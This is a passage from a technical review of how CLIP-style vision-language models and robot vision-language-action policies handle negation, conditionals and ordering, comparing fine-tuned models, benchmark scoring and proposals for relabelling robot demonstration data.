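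Better evidence comes from moving the text encoder to a different task. Park and colleagues put NegationCLIP's encoder into the image generator Stable Diffusion without retraining the generator. On 107 prompts such as "a dog not running", the share of images that showed the subject and matched the negation rose from 29.5% to 44.9%. TNG-CLIP's encoder produced a similar gain on 2,000 prompts, from 32.6% to 45.7%.

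TNG-CLIP also beat the NegFull model on NegBench's COCO questions, 52.5% to 46.9%. These figures come from Cai and colleagues' own tests, in which plain CLIP scored 16.3%, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above. Over ten runs, generating new negations in every training pass averaged 51.6%, against 49.5% for a fixed set. The difference is small but larger than chance would explain, and it again suggests that variety helps.

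### How CoN-CLIP learned a shortcut

Singh and colleagues trained CoN-CLIP to push each image away from a negated caption, which always denies something visible in that image. Each training example also includes a second image, chosen as a rough match for the negated caption.

Accuracy on 40,000 held-out examples rose from 65.7% to 99.7%. But the negated caption is always wrong in this test, so CoN-CLIP may just have learned to avoid negation words. An ablation fits this explanation. A model trained with only the part of the loss that compares each image with true and negated captions scored 99.8%, slightly higher than the full method.

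When Alhamoud and colleagues plotted CoN-CLIP's text vectors, the negated captions for different objects fell close to a single point. If "no cat" and "no dog" both have the vector z, then for every image vector u

cos(u, "no cat") = cos(u, "no dog") = cos(u, z)

and the model can't use the excluded object to rank images. It has learned to recognise negation at the cost of forgetting what the sentence negates.

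Sammani and colleagues found that CoN-CLIP returned unrelated pictures for some negated queries. They described this as a complete collapse, but their own scores suggest a milder failure. On their short SimpleNeg queries, CoN-CLIP's top result was correct 30.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for plain CLIP. A model that had lost all information about the scene would be correct far less often. On NegBench's longer captions, CoN-CLIP found the right kind of scene as often as plain CLIP did.

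Xu (2026), in *Omni-NegCLIP*, tested whether training on both kinds of negation avoids the shortcut. CC-Neg denies things that are in the picture, so its negated captions are false. NegRefCOCOg's descriptions are true of one image and false of another, so avoiding negated text doesn't help. These are the results for the smallest CLIP:

| Model | CC-Neg | NegRefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.7% | 57.7% |
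| CoN-CLIP | 99.7% | 55.2% |
| NegationCLIP | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.6% | 64.6% |

CoN-CLIP and NegationCLIP each improved only on the kind of negation they were trained on, while Omni-NegCLIP improved on both. When Xu removed the part of the loss that pulls images towards true negated captions, the NegRefCOCOg score fell to 54.8%. Training data evidently needs to include negated captions that are true as well as ones that are false. Even with both, Omni-NegCLIP got more than a third of the NegRefCOCOg items wrong and beat NegationCLIP by only three items.

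Xu also found that training the early layers of the text encoder improved CLIP's handling of negation more than training the later ones, so Omni-NegCLIP changes only the first six of the twelve layers. This is consistent with the probes and causal tracing described earlier, which located the negation signal at around layer 4.

### Rescoring the fine-tuned models

NegBench's search task marks one image as correct for each caption. Many COCO photographs would fit the caption "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight". If 20 images fit a caption equally well, even a perfect model would put the marked one in its top five only a quarter of the time.

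The same problem affects training, because CLIP's loss treats every other image in the batch as a mismatch for a caption, even images that a negated caption describes correctly. A model may therefore learn to give "no dog" a low similarity to pictures without dogs.

Because labels were missing, Sammani and colleagues used Qwen3-VL to judge the top results, as in their steering tests. Alhamoud and colleagues trained the CC12M model in the table on negated captions. It is apparently their NegFull version, since its recall is about the same. The third column of figures is the second divided by the first.

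| Model | Right scene | Right scene, object absent | Object absent when scene is right | SimpleNeg, both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.2% | 40.3% | 85% | 44.9% |
| CoN-CLIP | 47.2% | 41.6% | 88% | 30.7% |
| CC12M | 49.9% | 43.8% | 88% | 53.1% |
| NegCLIP | 62.0% | 53.1% | 86% | 46.0% |

On NegBench, training on millions of negated captions improved the top result by only 3.5 points. NegCLIP did much better, and Sammani and colleagues attribute this to its more varied training, which contrasts properties and spatial relations as well as negations.

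The third column suggests a different reading. NegCLIP's lead comes from finding the right scene, not from avoiding the excluded object. Once the scene was right, the object was absent about as often with NegCLIP as with plain CLIP. NegCLIP had trained on COCO captions, and NegBench's photographs come from COCO, which probably helped. On SimpleNeg, the order reversed and the CC12M model led NegCLIP by 7 points. (Steering plain CLIP did about as well there, with no retraining.)

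The unlabelled images affect the scores more than the ranking. Plain CLIP put the marked image first for 24% of NegBench captions, but the judge accepted its top result for 40%. Both methods ranked the four models in the same order. The judge is mainly useful for scoring whether a model finds the scene separately from whether it respects the negation. Its results also show that NegBench leaves little room to improve at respecting the negation, since the excluded object is usually absent anyway.

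### Three proposals for robot data

For robot instructions, Wanna and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- targeted augmentation, which uses paraphrases and templates to add underrepresented patterns to existing datasets;
- transfer from text with richer language, such as written procedures and conversations about a shared scene;
- guidance that asks annotators to include the missing constructions.

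They think their audit best supports the first and third. For new datasets, they suggest an interface that prompts annotators to reword repetitive commands as they type. They also recommend more interactive collection, as in SCOUT, where people talked to a robot controlled by a hidden operator.

Many of the researchers' concrete suggestions, such as synonyms, different word orders and more adverbs, would not add negations or conditions. A paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original command, and "pick up the spoon" doesn't exclude anything. Adding an exclusion requires knowing what else is on the table. The audit also measured only text, and the researchers acknowledge that earlier findings don't isolate linguistic diversity as a cause of better performance.

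Transfer from the VLM may not be enough by itself. APT, the VLA designed to keep more of its VLM's knowledge, still followed only 8% of negated commands.

### Relabelling one scene

Augmentation is attractive because writing text takes less work than recording demonstrations. Suppose a table holds a cup, a bowl, a knife and a tray, and a lamp beside it is on. In one recording, the robot puts the cup on the tray, then the bowl. The original label might be "put the cup and bowl on the tray", but other commands fit the same movements. The accompanying table pairs each new command with a contrasting recording from the same scene.

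| Construction | Recording: cup, then bowl | Contrasting recording |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Put everything on the tray except the knife" | Knife only: "Put everything on the tray except the cup and the bowl" |
| Condition | "If the lamp is on, put the cup and bowl on the tray, otherwise the knife" | Knife only: "If the lamp is off, put the cup and bowl on the tray, otherwise the knife" |
| Order | "Put the cup on the tray, then the bowl" | Bowl, then cup: "Put the cup on the tray after the bowl" |

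The first command is useful for training only if the knife is present, because otherwise the exclusion makes no difference. Captions follow the opposite rule, since "no umbrella" is true only if the umbrella is absent. A program that chose absent objects, as the caption method does, would produce useless exclusions.

The untaken branch of a conditional has to be possible in the scene, for a similar reason. If there were no knife, the robot could pick the cup and bowl by elimination, without checking the lamp. The dataset also needs scenes with the lamp off. Otherwise, a policy could learn to take the first branch for instructions with "on" and the second for instructions with "off", without checking the lamp.

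Relabelling a single recording isn't enough, even in a suitable scene. If every recording of this table shows the cup and bowl going onto the tray, a policy can still learn the movement without using the words. Contrasting recordings of the same table prevent this. If a dataset has none, someone has to record or simulate more demonstrations, because new text can't supply the missing movements.

### Experiments with richer robot instructions

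In 2026, several research groups tested richer instructions for robots, though mostly not these constructions. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) used the VLM Gemini 2.5 Pro to relabel demonstrations from LIBERO. Given the instruction and the first image, the VLM lists the steps of the task, then finds where each step begins and ends in the video. It also rewords each step using details of the scene, so "pick up the blue coffee mug" might become "retrieve the coffee mug next to the laptop". Asking the VLM to divide the video without first listing the steps worked poorly.

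The process turned 82 tasks into 146 subtasks. The researchers trained two policies, Octo and π0-FAST, on the original data alone, with the subtasks added, and with the reworded subtasks added. They report that the augmented data improved performance on unseen tasks and goals. This could help a robot that receives its subtasks from a planner. But the process divides sequences into single steps, so it doesn't teach a policy to follow "first the cup, then the bowl" as one command.

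Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Instruct Your Robot*, added longer descriptions to existing demonstrations. A VLM described each clip in four ways, covering the motion, the scene, the arm's pose and the purpose of the step. A small model, the instructor, then learned to choose a suitable description to add to each command at run time. Success on RoboCasa rose by 5 percentage points with no new demonstrations. This was within 3 points of the success rate from choosing the best type of description for each task in hindsight.

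Whether the extra text helped depended on the type of description. On a second set of benchmarks, MolmoSpaces, the VLA averaged 44% with ordinary labels, 44% with descriptions of the arm's pose and 48% with descriptions of each step's purpose. None of the four types of description is designed to add exclusions or conditions. Part of the RoboCasa gain may come from the extra information the instructor supplies during use, rather than from a better understanding of the user's words.

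*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) notes that each recording in current datasets usually has one instruction, which stays the same while the robot's movements change. The paper hypothesizes that this makes it harder for policies to learn instructions about how to carry out a task. If so, training a robot to follow a command like "stop if it spills" may require labels tied to particular moments, and recordings in which something spills and the robot stops.

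Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of adding a missing construction. Adding demonstrations of negated commands to the training data raised their three policies' average success on those commands from 6% to 76%. Scarce training data is therefore a large part of the problem, at least for the 13 commands used in both training and testing.

No comparable experiment seems to exist for conditionals. One could relabel a fixed set of demonstrations with different shares of conditional commands, then test the resulting policies on new conditions and objects. Like the CLIP study by Alhamoud and colleagues, the experiment would need a control, in this case a policy given the same amount of extra training on ordinary commands. Otherwise, a general benefit of more training could be mistaken for better handling of conditionals.
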